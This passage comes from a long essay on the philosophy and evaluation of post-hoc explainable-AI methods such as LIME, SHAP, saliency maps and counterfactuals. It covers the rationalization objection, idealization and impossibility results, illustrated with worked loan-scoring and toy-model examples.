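LIME would not actually give her that line, because it fits a new one for each case. Babic and Cohen acknowledge this and think it makes things worse. Two rejected applicants in different parts of the chart will receive different lines, and each one's line would have admitted the other. If they compare their lines, they will conclude that the school has misled at least one of them. Babic and Cohen liken this to a person who turns a man down because he is under six feet tall and a month later is dating someone who is five foot eight.

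The comparison seems unfair to local explanations. In the previous section, the line 2x − 1 approximated x² near x = 1. Near x = 3, the right line is 6x − 9. The two lines give different values everywhere except at x = 2, but offering both is not insincere, since each applies only near its own point. The dater stated a rule about all men, whereas a school that tells an applicant how much one more LSAT point is worth for people with scores like hers has stated no rule about anybody else. A school that leaves out "with scores like hers" does mislead people, but it can easily correct this by adding those words.

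In Babic and Cohen's other analogy, a defendant asks a judge's clerk why the judge denied parole. The clerk sees from the morning's decisions that everyone granted parole had earned a high-school equivalency diploma in prison, and tells the defendant that the missing diploma was the reason. The clerk might just as well have noticed that they all wore blue T-shirts. Babic and Cohen say that an explanation algorithm cannot distinguish between these two explanations. That is true of a surrogate fitted only to recorded decisions. But LIME alters the inputs separately, so it can resubmit the same case to the judge with a diploma added, and then with a different shirt, to see whether the decision changes.

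Part of their case still holds. As they point out, mathematics alone doesn't determine how LIME should measure closeness to the original input, how heavily it should penalise complexity, or which family of simple models it should search. An applicant can therefore receive several different explanations of the same decision, and the choice between them may have little to do with the network.

Whether sincerity matters depends on why someone wants the explanation. According to Babic and Cohen, Gillian Hadfield argues that a bank that refuses a loan need only give some legitimate reason consistent with the applicant's file, even if a different reason led to the refusal. Babic and Cohen reply that people who ask for a reason want the actual one. In *The Problem of Insincere, Post-Hoc AI Explanations*, a favourable review of their article, Price (2025) agrees where procedural justice is at stake.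 In other areas, perhaps including much of medicine, Price thinks we might give up some understanding for better performance. Hadfield's proposal does not help a scientist who wants to understand a model, because she learns nothing about the output from a legitimate reason that had no effect on it.

Another line of defence is that human experts rationalise too. *Position: In Defence of Post-Hoc Explainability* notes that experts who explain their judgments after the fact can still perform reliably. Their reliability is a good reason to trust their judgments, but a much weaker reason to trust their accounts of how they reached them. The paper does make empirical validation a condition of learning anything from such accounts.

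### The argument in premises

Fleisher puts the objection into what he takes to be its best form, roughly as follows:

1. The explaining model uses a different algorithm from the model it explains.
2. The explaining model is imperfectly faithful, so it sometimes predicts something different.
3. An explanation with both of these features probably does not provide a significant degree of understanding.
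4. So XAI explanations do not provide a significant degree of understanding.

Fleisher refers to a different *function* in his formal statement of the first premise, but elsewhere he refers to a different *algorithm*, which is the better term. Two algorithms can compute the same function in different ways, as when one child works out six times seven by repeated addition and another remembers the answer. If the two functions differed, their outputs would differ for at least one input, and the second premise would add almost nothing to the first.

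The objection's conclusion is weaker than the charge of ersatz understanding. On this view, people get some real understanding from XAI, but too little to be useful. Fleisher chose this version because its premises are easier to defend, which makes it harder for him to refute.

Fleisher accepts the first two premises. People use surrogates because they work differently from deep networks, and a readable surrogate that matched an opaque model on every input would make the opaque model unnecessary. He recognises, though, that a surrogate can match the model perfectly over a small range of inputs. Whether the objection succeeds therefore depends on the third premise.

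### Gases and vampire bats

Fleisher's reply relies heavily on his account of understanding, on which a person understands why something is so by grasping information about causal patterns. A causal pattern, a notion he takes from Angela Potochnik, is a regularity in how one thing responds when somebody intervenes on another. The regularity can have exceptions and hold only in some circumstances, and it leaves out most of the causal history. Someone who thinks that explaining a network requires describing how its layers produce the output will not accept this account. On Fleisher's view, a correct statement that lower debt would have raised the output is explanatory, whatever happens in the layers.

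Scientists routinely find such patterns using idealizations. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure P and volume V of a gas to its amount n and temperature T, where R is a constant. The model behind it treats molecules as tiny elastic balls that take up almost no space and do not attract one another. No real molecules fit this description, and the van der Waals equation corrects for their size and attraction. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin in a 25-litre container, the two equations give pressures within half a per cent of each other. In a half-litre container, the ideal gas law gives about 49 atmospheres and the van der Waals equation about 39. So the simpler law misrepresents how gases work and sometimes predicts badly, yet students who learn it understand gases better than they did before.

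Fleisher's other example departs further from reality. A vampire bat has to feed every night, and when one comes home hungry, others regurgitate blood for it. This generosity is hard to explain if individuals compete with one another. Gerald Wilkinson showed that it can be understood as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which refusing to help is better for a player in any single round, but helping those who have helped you is better in the long run. The model assumes that bats always interact in pairs, that they reproduce asexually, and that there are infinitely many of them. The size of a population and the way it reproduces do affect its evolution, but biologists set these factors aside because including them would make the effect of reciprocity harder to see.

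### LIME as an idealized model

According to Fleisher, LIME's misrepresentations have the same benefits as those in idealized models. The most obvious is simplicity, since a patient person could work out a LIME equation with pen and paper. Fleisher admits that simplicity proves little by itself, because it is easy to invent a simple model that is just false.

Another benefit is what he calls flagging. The ideal gas law sets the attraction between molecules to zero, which is so obviously untrue that a competent reader understands that the attraction makes no important difference at ordinary pressures. LIME similarly greys out the parts of a photograph that hardly affected the classification. In one well-known case, a classifier seemed good at telling wolves from huskies, but the parts that LIME picked out as important showed snow rather than the animals, so the classifier would have failed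 on wolves photographed in summer.

Idealizations also help people focus on one causal pattern by suppressing others, as in the bat model. LIME does this by testing only inputs close to the original, so a feature that matters only if it changes a lot can seem irrelevant. Fleisher defends this on practical grounds, arguing that a loan applicant would rather hear that a small rise in income would help than that an enormous change in her existing loans would.

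A small invented example shows what this can cost. A bank's model h computes a score by subtracting debt from income, both in thousands, and takes off another 50 if the applicant has more than five loans. It approves anyone who scores at least 20. An applicant with an income of 60, debts of 30 and eight loans scores 60 − 30 − 50 = −20, and the model refuses her. Suppose LIME tests only small changes, varying the number of loans between seven and nine. None of these changes takes her down to five, so the fitted surrogate is

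g = income − debt − 50,

which gives the number of loans a weight of zero. Within that range g agrees with h exactly. But what sank the application was the number of loans. With five loans and the same income and debt she would have scored 30 and been successful, whereas without reducing the number of loans or her debt she would need an income of 100.

A zero can have two meanings. When LIME is flagging, it means the feature makes no important difference, but when LIME is focusing, it may mean the feature makes a great difference only when it changes by more than LIME allowed. The applicant sees the same blank space on the chart in both cases. Biologists who use the bat model don't have this problem because they chose to leave out sexual reproduction and know why.

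Fleisher has a partial answer. He treats simplicity, flagging and focusing only as signs that a misrepresentation is an idealization and not a plain mistake. Like any scientific model, the explanation must also be well supported, for instance by accurate predictions. His conference abstract *Idealization and Explainable AI* adds that whether an idealization is suitable depends on the model and the audience. The surrogate g, which predicts perfectly within its range, would suit someone interested only in small changes, but not the applicant, who wants to know why she was refused.

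He also concedes that many current explanations may not be well supported, since different methods often disagree about which features matter most. He denies only that they *must* fail because they use a different algorithm or predict imperfectly. He seems right about this, since the gas law shows that neither feature prevents understanding in general. Brent Mittelstadt, Chris Russell and Sandra Wachter also noticed that XAI resembles scientific modelling, but they took the resemblance as a reason to doubt most XAI methods, though not their own counterfactual method. Anyone who takes that view has to explain why the same doubt doesn't extend to the gas law.

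### Páez on toy surrogates

Páez, in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, also thinks that simple surrogates can give understanding, but he focuses on global surrogates that non-experts can follow, such as short rule lists and small decision trees. He defends them by comparing them to toy models in science, such as Schelling's model of segregation. He doubts that local methods like LIME provide understanding by themselves. They explain single predictions, and a user who changes one input at a time collects separate correlations without learning how the model works as a whole.

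The loan example supports him. A decision tree fitted to the bank's model over its whole range would probably split first on whether the applicant has more than five loans, which the local surrogate missed.

Páez's main example is a tree that Bastani and colleagues extracted from a random forest, an opaque model that combines many decision trees. The forest classified patients as being at high or low risk of type 2 diabetes from their prescriptions, demographic details and diagnosis codes. The extracted tree performed worse than the forest but better than other simple models. In a user study, people answered more questions about high-risk groups correctly with the tree than with a rule list. Páez thinks that someone understands a model when she can use it and work out what it would have done with other inputs. A surrogate like this tree helps with this if it approximates the model reasonably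 well and if user studies show that people can follow it. He notes that researchers often skip these studies. In one survey, only 36 of 117 papers evaluating counterfactual explanations included any.

User studies test whether people can read the tree, but people could also read a badly unfaithful tree. So the reply to the rationalization objection depends entirely on the other requirement, that the tree approximate the forest. Páez says only that what counts as "reasonably" close depends on what the user needs.

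Unlike Fleisher, Páez denies that these surrogates are idealizations of either standard kind. *Galilean* idealizations are distortions that make a calculation manageable until better mathematics or computers arrive. No one intends to remove a surrogate's distortions later, since removing them all would turn it back into the opaque model. *Aristotelian*, or minimalist, idealizations leave out only factors that make no difference to what one wants to explain. Páez argues that surrogates cannot be of this kind either, because there are usually many equally accurate simple models that use different features (the Rashomon effect). If the features that make a difference are fixed, these models can't all use the right ones. He adds that there is no known ground truth against which to check surrogates.

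That last claim looks wrong. A surrogate is supposed to match the model it stands in for, and anyone with access to the model can run it to check. Páez seems to have been misled by his examples. He takes his statement of the Rashomon effect from Letham and colleagues, who built short rule lists to predict strokes. He also cites Jung and colleagues, who built a checklist for deciding whether to release defendants before trial. It used only age and previous failures to appear in court, and on a dataset of 165,000 cases it did about as well as random forests trained on 64 features. Both methods, as he describes them, learn from records of what happened and not from an opaque model's predictions, so they are alternatives to opaque models rather than surrogates for them. Many different rule lists can predict strokes equally well, but that doesn't mean they all describe a given network equally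 well.

A weaker version of his argument still works. As the example of the third instrument showed, a surrogate can match a model's outputs while relying on the wrong features. This is a problem for Fleisher, who needs LIME to identify the right ones.

### Knowing what one has left out

Physicists know that molecules attract one another, and they can use the van der Waals equation to work out at what pressures the attraction begins to matter. Knoks and Raleigh's main reservation about XAI is that people who simplify a deep network lack comparable knowledge. A surrogate model's distortions are whatever remains after it is fitted to the network, and there is no independent description of how the network turns inputs into outputs to check them against.

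Fleisher anticipates a similar worry and replies that scientists are in roughly the same position. He says we know about the evolution of bats or the interactions of subatomic particles only through models, which we trust because they predict and explain well. This is overstated. Nobody has watched reciprocity evolve, but biologists knew that bats mate long before anyone applied game theory to them, so they can list the model's false assumptions without using the model. We lack such a list for a surrogate.

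On the other hand, Knoks and Raleigh seem to underrate the access people have. Anyone who can run the bank's model can change the number of loans from eight to five and see the refusal turn into an approval. Economists can't experiment on an economy so freely. But it is hard to know which experiments to run. With 30 yes-or-no inputs there are more than a billion possible cases, so one can usually test a surrogate only on a sample, which may miss a rule that applies to a few unusual cases. Such tests also don't show why the surrogate and the model disagree, only where they do.

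Knoks and Raleigh do not think the problem is insoluble. They want a principled way of telling when a surrogate usefully simplifies a network and when it oversimplifies, and they don't think laypeople's reports of being satisfied with an explanation could provide one. They have since returned to the subject in *Skepticism about Post-hoc Explainability and Idealized Models* (2025), published in the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*.

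### Sullivan's tests for an idealization

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, proposes a procedure for making this distinction. She agrees with Fleisher that falsehood alone is no objection to an explanation, but besides the gas law she also considers a model of nitrogen pollution that the Dutch health institute RIVM built in 2021. To save computing time, the institute treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only five kilometres and nitrogen from farms as travelling much further. As a result, the model attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the institute later removed the assumption. The gas law and the nitrogen model both contained deliberate falsehoods, so one needs a way to tell the good ones from the bad.

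Sullivan's framework has four stages, which cover the explanation's purpose, the practice of idealization it belongs to, the ideals and rules that govern that practice, and how the result looks to the people who receive it. An idealization has to meet the standard at every stage, and the stages have to fit together. A distortion that is harmless for one purpose can be a serious fault for another. The local surrogate from the loan example is a good test case.

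Suppose LIME is being used to understand why the model refused the applicant. This purpose needs stating because the paper that introduced LIME described its purpose as establishing trust, and Sullivan points out that trust can mean different things. Patients often trust a diagnosis without understanding the reasoning behind it, while in other settings people won't trust a decision until they understand the reasoning.

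Sullivan assumes, as a working hypothesis, that XAI methods aim at minimalist idealization, which Páez calls Aristotelian. She follows Michael Strevens's version, in which a modeller may distort only what makes no difference to the phenomenon. The gas law qualifies because physicists can add successive terms for the interactions between molecules, and these contribute almost nothing at low pressure and high temperature. Sullivan objects that Fleisher shows only that LIME aims at this kind of idealization, not that it succeeds.

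Sullivan suggests three rules for testing whether a method lives up to the ideals of simplicity and isolating the features that make a difference. *Map* requires the explanation and the model to give the same output for every input. *Elimination* requires that removing the parts of the input that the explanation treats as irrelevant not change the model's decision. *Prob* relaxes either rule so that the rule need only hold with a probability above some threshold.

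The surrogate g = income − debt − 50 fails map because it is 50 too low for everyone with five loans or fewer. That is hardly a fair test of a local explanation. But if we restrict map to the surrogate's own neighbourhood, g passes because it matches the model perfectly there, even though it still misses the reason for the refusal. Sullivan herself makes the general point that map ignores which features an explanation treats as relevant.

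Elimination does better, but its result depends on how the feature is removed. The surrogate treats the number of loans as irrelevant, so removing that number should change nothing. If we replace it with the average applicant's number, say two, the score rises to 30 and the model approves the loan, so the surrogate fails, as it should. But if we replace it with a number from the surrogate's neighbourhood, say seven, the model still refuses the loan and the surrogate passes. Sullivan doesn't settle what counts as removing a feature. Shapley values have the same problem, since they depend on what counts as a missing input.

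The applicant would probably see a bar chart with bars for income and debt and none for loans. She needs to know that the chart covers only small changes, and telling her just that it simplifies the model would not help much. Sullivan counts an explanation as successful at the presentation stage only if people recognise its limited scope. She also warns against explanation hacking, in which someone exploits the flexibility of the methods to show users only the explanations they will like.

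Sullivan herself concludes that LIME and SHAP are both subject to idealization failure. Neither agrees with the model perfectly, and even an 80 per cent chance of agreement may be too low if the explanation is supposed to identify causes. She knows of no experiment that tests elimination directly, so she cites evidence that people can manipulate the methods into hiding the feature that matters most, and infers that the methods do not reliably conform to elimination. This inference is reasonable but indirect, because a model built to fool LIME shows that LIME can fail, not how often it fails on ordinary models. Map is also an odd test for SHAP, whose scores by construction add up to the model's output for the case in question. Sullivan's verdict therefore shows that the comparison with the gas law is not yet justified, but not that any particular explanation is deceptive.

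### Counterfactuals and the purpose of advice

Defenders of counterfactual explanations sometimes say that such explanations cannot be false, since they come from running the model itself. Sullivan replies that they still idealize, because a method has to select a few counterfactuals from many, and the selection implies that these are the ones that matter.

Most of the difficulty here arises at the purpose stage. People use counterfactuals both to understand a decision and to find out how to get a better one next time. Computer scientists call the second purpose *recourse*. Sullivan allows a method to change one feature and hold the others fixed when the purpose is understanding the model, but not when it is recourse. Suppose the loan applicant asks what would happen if she paid off all her debts. With the number of loans held at eight, her score would be 60 − 0 − 50 = 10, and the model would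 still refuse her. This is true of the model but terrible advice, because someone who has paid off everything no longer has eight loans, and the model would give her a score of 60.

Advice can also hide reasons. If an applicant's race or gender made the greatest difference to a decision, no recourse explanation can mention it, because she can't act on it. Sullivan thinks recourse can legitimately leave out the main reason for a decision, as long as it is clearly presented as advice and not as an explanation. Several studies confuse the two by judging recourse methods on how well users understand the model's decisions, when they should test whether users could follow the advice. She adds that most recourse methods don't even try to model how the features are causally related. She counts these as failures too, but thinks that one probabilistic method, designed for cases where causal knowledge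 is incomplete, might succeed.

### Using several explanations together

One of Sullivan's remedies is to give up on minimalist idealization and use several imperfect models together. Chemists do this when they use both valence bond and molecular orbital models, although the two rest on incompatible assumptions. LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals could complement one another in the same way. The rules for each method could then be less demanding, and anyone trying to manipulate the explanations would have to manipulate the results of every method.

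For the bank's model this works rather well. The local surrogate gives income a weight of +1, debt −1 and the number of loans 0. Suppose the average applicant has an income of 50, debts of 25 and two loans, and scores 25. Shapley values that use these averages for missing inputs give income +10, debt −5 and loans −50, which add up to the fall from 25 to −20. A counterfactual method that searches widely enough will find that five loans would have been few enough. The surrogate's weight of 0 for loans is compatible with the Shapley value of −50 because, as with the two instruments, they measure different things. The surrogate gives the effect of a unit change, and the Shapley value gives the effect of having eight loans instead of the average two.

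Sullivan says this remedy needs a rule for combining conflicting explanations, and admits that nobody has one. The example suggests that the rule should not be to average them, because the average of 0 and −50 is −25, which doesn't correspond to any question someone would ask about the loan. Labeling each number with the change it measures would be better, but the user would still have more to take in. Sullivan cites evidence that several explanations at once can confuse people, so she thinks the approach may suit only engineers who are auditing a model.

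She also suggests that XAI may need its own theory of idealization. Scientific idealizations usually move away from particular cases towards general patterns, while local methods distort a model's general behaviour to describe one case. She calls this, perhaps not entirely seriously, "hasty generalization idealization". Calling it a new kind of idealization would not make it legitimate, and she insists that someone would first have to show why understanding a model in this way is worth the distortion.

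## Measured failures of explanation methods

Fleisher and Páez both defend simplified explanations, provided they match the model well enough. Since about 2018, computer scientists have been testing whether the common methods meet this condition, and pessimists often cite the results. Researchers have since fixed some of the faults that the best-known early experiments exposed, and have shown that others are harder to avoid.

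### Saliency maps of a ruined network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests for maps that highlight the important parts of an image. In one, they replaced a network's trained weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input. This destroys everything the network has learned, so a map that depends on that learning should change greatly. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. Such a network can only guess about new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on correct labels.

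Maps made from plain gradients and from a related method called GradCAM changed in both tests. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero as it passes them back through the network, stayed almost the same however many weights were random. An edge detector, a program that outlines the shapes in a photograph without using the classifier, produced very similar pictures. Someone who finds such a map convincing may just be recognising the outline of the bird in the photograph.

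Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. The bird was still visible in its map after many layers had been randomized, but the positive and negative scores no longer matched the original ones. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that visual inspection is a poor way to judge a map.

Optimists can rightly reply that a defect in one method doesn't show that the whole class is defective. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), one of several follow-ups, reports that every method tested that leaves the gradients unmodified does respond to random weights, which suggests that modifying the gradients causes the failure. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) describes a repaired version of another method, which multiplies gradients by inputs, and the leftover picture largely disappears.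 Researchers now use the test to check new work, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which applies it to the maps of a new image classifier.

Passing the test proves little, however. A program that used a network's weights to generate random speckle would pass, because its map would change completely whenever the weights changed.

### When methods disagree

A user who avoids the defective methods still has to choose among the others. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. The data scientists considered methods to disagree if they picked different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs. All but one thought the scores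 themselves could not be compared across methods.

Krishna and colleagues then applied six methods to models trained on criminal records, loan applications, news articles and photographs. For a network that sorted news by topic, they compared the 11 words that each method ranked highest. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one in ten of those words had the same rank on both lists. On photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when they scored patches of the image, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 means the same order and 0 no relation). But Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, had a correlation of 0.001 when they scored single pixels.

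Some of this disagreement is only apparent. Gradients and Shapley values measure different things, so they can have opposite signs. In the model h = x1 − x2, the gradient for x2 is always −1. But if the second instrument reads −3 and its average reading is 0, the Shapley value for x2, with averages in place of missing inputs, is +3, because a reading of −3 gives a higher output than the average reading would. The data scientists would call this a disagreement, although both numbers are correct.

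The experiments fit this diagnosis fairly well. On the criminal records, plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, which also measures the effect of small changes to the input. Integrated Gradients agreed with gradients multiplied by inputs, and both measure contributions relative to a baseline. Gradients and Integrated Gradients disagreed strongly. The methods also disagreed about logistic regression, a simple model whose weights people can read directly, so opacity can't be the only cause of disagreement.

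In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed researchers and data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know what to do.

### Two Shapley values for the same reading

Methods can also differ without anyone noticing. For the original readings, x1 = 5 and x2 = 3, replacing missing inputs with averages gave Shapley values of +5 and −3, while the conditional version, which uses expected outputs, gave +2.25 and −0.25. Both versions rank x1 first and give x2 a negative score, so they agree perfectly by the data scientists' criteria. But the steps behind the second pair show that the two versions describe different things.

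If neither reading is known, the expected output is 0. If only x1 = 5 is known, the expected value of x2 is 2.5, so the expected output is 5 − 2.5 = 2.5. If only x2 = 3 is known, the expected value of x1 is also 3, so the expected output is 3 − 3 = 0. If both are known, the output is 5 − 3 = 2.

| Order of joining | What x1 adds | What x2 adds |
|---|---|---|
| x1 first, then x2 | 2.5 − 0 = +2.5 | 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 |
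| x2 first, then x1 | 2 − 0 = +2 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Average | +2.25 | −0.25 |

The values +5 and −3 describe the model. Each is the change in output when that reading replaces an average one and the other reading stays fixed. The values +2.25 and −0.25 describe the information in the readings. Suppose someone knows the model and how the readings usually go together. Each value is how much she should revise her expectation of the output when she learns that reading, averaged over the cases where she does and does not already know the other one.

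The choice can determine whether an input the model doesn't use gets credit. The third instrument from earlier always gives the same reading as the first, but the model h = x1 − x2 doesn't use x3. When averages replace missing inputs, x3 scores zero. In the conditional version, x1 and x3 get about +1.17 each and x2 gets about −0.33, because x3 is exactly as informative as x1. An auditor who relied on the conditional version to check whether the model used x3 would wrongly conclude that it did.

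Watson (2022), in *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning*, argues that the dispute over which version is correct disappears once people say what they want to explain. For auditing a model, he recommends measures that ignore the connections between inputs. For learning about the system behind the data, he recommends conditional measures together with an explicit causal model. The advice about audits seems right, but changing inputs separately can create impossible cases, such as pregnant men, and a model's behaviour on these may be a poor guide to how it treats real people.

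### Unstable rankings

Even a single method with a fixed definition can give different results for the same model. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) describes a credit-scoring model whose set of important features, as measured by approximate SHAP values, changes with the random seed. More computation can fix this, because the exact values don't depend on the seed.

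*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once, and the computer program Lean has checked the proof. The third instrument shows roughly why. The models x1 − x2 and x3 − x2 make identical predictions on real data, and training could produce either. A faithful ranking puts x1 above x3 for the first model and x3 above x1 for the second. A stable ranking has to be the same for both models, and a complete ranking has to put one of x1 and x3 above the other, so a ranking that is both stable and complete will be unfaithful to one of the models.

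This rules out a single ranking that fits every equally good model, but each model can still have its own correct ranking. The result is therefore a much bigger problem for a scientist who hopes the ranking will stay the same after retraining than for an engineer who wants to debug one network.

### Finding a flaw that nobody suspected

LIME exposed models that relied on newsgroup headers and on snow in photographs of wolves, which made explanations look like a good way to catch models that rely on irrelevant signals. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this by planting such signals. Using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, they added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They counted a model as relying on the signal if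 adding it to images from other classes switched more than 85 per cent of the predictions to the marked class. For a normal model, the figure had to be below 10 per cent.

When the experimenters knew what to look for, feature attribution detected the tag and the stripes but did less well with the blur. When they looked only at images without the signal, they could not reliably tell the flawed models from the normal ones. Attribution methods also appeared to show that a model relied on a signal when it did not.

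In a separate study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, judged whether a dog-breed classifier was ready for use. Some received a warning about possible spurious signals. None of the three kinds of explanation helped unwarned participants notice that the classifier relied on such signals. Among those warned, only concept activation helped, and only when the signals were visible. Concept activation measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user names in advance.

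Testing on images without the signal puts saliency maps at a disadvantage, since no map can highlight a tag that isn't there. But the test is realistic, because an engineer who has never thought about hospital tags has no reason to select images that contain one. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) introduces another measure for flaws the user doesn't know about and concludes, more hopefully, that some explanations may be effective. The difficulty raised by the user study remains, though, because a measure can register differences that people miss.

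A better answer for the optimist is to use explanations to check a specific suspicion. Adebayo and colleagues similarly recommend, for visible signals, choosing images that contain the suspected signal and computing the attribution for the class it goes with. This works as a check, but because of the false alarms, a positive result needs confirming, for example by removing the tag and running the model again.

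### What the theorems rule out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider a user who wants to know how a model responds to changes in one input near a given case, such as whether a higher income would raise a loan applicant's score. Their main theorem covers every attribution method that satisfies *completeness* and *linearity*, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Completeness means that the attribution scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a set of baseline cases. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input's attribution score depends only on its own function.

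The theorem also requires two assumptions. First, the input can vary continuously around the case, and some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood that interests the user. Second, the class of possible models is rich enough that, whatever a model does inside the neighbourhood, it can follow any of a wide range of simple patterns outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size usually meet the second assumption.

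An example with a single input illustrates the theorem. The case is x = 1 and the baseline is x = 0. Model A outputs x. Model B outputs 3x until x reaches 0.5, and 2 − x after that. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the case, so any complete method must give x a score of 1 − 0 = 1 in both. The user therefore can't tell from the score which model she has, even though raising x to 1.1 raises A's output to 1.1 and lowers B's to 0.9.

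The theorem generalises this. Let the user choose between two hypotheses about the model's local behaviour, using only the attribution. Specificity is the probability that she keeps the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that she rejects it when the second is true, each measured for the least favourable model. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

which is no better than tossing a coin.

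Optimists can object that this is a worst case and that training doesn't produce arbitrary models, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images all the methods were close to guessing, but the researchers treated each pixel as a separate feature, and people rarely want to know about a single pixel.

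The experiment about raising and lowering inputs has a further weakness. The experimenters took a high score to mean that raising the input would raise the output, which is wrong even for h = x1 − x2. If x2 is −3 and its average is 0, its score is +3, but raising x2 lowers the output. A careful user could divide the score by the input's difference from its average, 3/(−3), and recover the correct slope of −1. So some of the measured failure may come from the way the experimenters read the scores, although they took their rule from published applications. The theorem doesn't have this weakness because it covers every way of reading the scores.

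The theorem does leave a way out, which is to put the question directly to the model. Suppose the user wants to know whether an input has any effect within a distance δ. If the output can't change faster than a known rate L, and an effect of size ε would matter, then n random trials will detect such an effect with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ,

and they will never report an effect that isn't there. For δ = 0.05, ε = 0.01 and L = 1, five trials are enough for a 92 per cent chance of detection. For ten inputs that may act together, the number is about 20,000, and it grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

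*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) cites this as evidence that methods built for a specific task can succeed where general-purpose ones fail. That is correct and is the best reply to the theorem. But task-specific methods require users to know what they want to ask, and many people turn to SHAP because they don't yet have a question and hope to find one in the scores.

Some explanation methods also have positive guarantees, but these mostly hold for simple models. On a statistics blog, Jessica Hullman describes a 2023 talk in which the computer scientist Ulrike von Luxburg presented an extension of Shapley values that also scores combinations of up to n inputs. If no more than n inputs interact in the model, these scores describe it faithfully. For a model that just adds up separate effects, ordinary Shapley values are enough. In a deep network many inputs may interact, and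 30 inputs already form 142,506 groups of five, which is too many scores for anyone to read.

Other proofs concern how long it takes to find a good explanation. Oh reports that Bassan and colleagues (2024) and Adolfi and colleagues (2025) proved many such tasks to be NP-hard or worse, including the search for small circuits inside a network. For NP-hard problems, all known algorithms can take impossibly long as the problem grows. For example, someone might claim that the values of ten inputs are sufficient for the output of a model with 30 yes-or-no inputs. Checking this by brute force takes about a million runs, one for each setting of the other 20 inputs. Finding the *smallest* sufficient set could mean repeating this kind of check for a large share of the billion or so possible sets.

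These results also concern the worst case. A particular network may have a structure that makes the search easy, and a user may be content with a set that is sufficient 99 per cent of the time. Unless some very widely held beliefs about computation are false, the proofs rule out a fast general procedure that always finds a short explanation that is guaranteed to be faithful. They don't imply that any particular explanation is unfaithful.

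### Error rates and severe tests

Watson thinks the field's problems come from three conceptual mistakes. One is that researchers don't say whether an explanation should be faithful to the model or to the world. Another is that they treat an explanation as a finished product rather than an exchange in which the user can ask further questions. The third, which bears most directly on the experiments, is that most methods have no error rates. Watson borrows the idea of a severe test from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. A claim passes a severe test only if the test would probably have exposed any faults in the claim. A heat map has not passed such a test if it comes with no estimate of how often such maps are wrong.

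Watson's example is the size of the region in which a method like LIME fits its line. Suppose a model outputs x³ − x and we want to explain its behaviour at x = 0. A straight line fitted by least squares to evenly spread points between −a and a has a slope of 3a²/5 − 1. The slope is about −0.99 for a = 0.1, about 0 for a = 1.29, and +1.4 for a = 2. The same input therefore appears to lower the output, make no difference or raise it, depending on the size of the region. Watson suggests showing users how the weights and their margins of error change with that size. This would take more work, but users could see when a straight line is a bad description.

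He also mentions methods that already do better. Anchors, by the inventors of LIME, looks for conditions under which the model gives the same prediction with at least a chosen probability. The sensitivity and specificity that Bilodeau and colleagues calculate are error rates of the kind Watson wanted. So researchers can test explanations severely, although several popular methods do badly in such tests. People can also manipulate explanations to make a biased model look fair, which is another reason not to accept them untested.

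### Agreement as a test

If methods often disagree, perhaps we can trust them more when they agree. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge 2025) develops this idea into a set of criteria. First, each method has to be robust by itself, giving similar explanations for similar cases or models and different explanations for different ones. Then several methods with the same goal have to agree about the same case, again without giving everything the same explanation. The maps that stayed the same when the weights were randomized fail the requirement to explain different models differently, and LIME and SHAP often fail the requirement to agree. Schuster and Boge consider the criteria necessary but not sufficient, since several methods can agree and all be wrong.

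Requiring a common goal is sensible because it stops anyone from treating the gradient of −1 and the Shapley value of +3 as a conflict. But agreement is good evidence only if the methods would have made different mistakes. LIME and the version of SHAP that Krishna and colleagues tested both fit a weighted linear model to altered copies of the input, so their correlation of 0.90 on photographs is weaker evidence than it seems.

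Similar cases also may not always need similar explanations. A network that outputs the absolute value of its input gives 0.01 for both 0.01 and −0.01. The inputs are almost the same and the outputs are identical, but the correct gradients are +1 and −1. A method that smoothed out this difference would be more robust but less faithful. Different explanations for similar cases are better treated as a warning sign, and a reason to check whether the model itself changes abruptly.

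Schuster and Boge seem too pessimistic when they say that there is no ground truth about what an explanation should be, and that consistency is therefore generally the only available check. The 2022 study of spurious signals had a ground truth because the experimenters planted the signals, and Bilodeau and colleagues obtained one by running the model on altered inputs. Both approaches need a precise question, but when there is one, they provide better evidence than consistency does.

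### Research and practice in 2026

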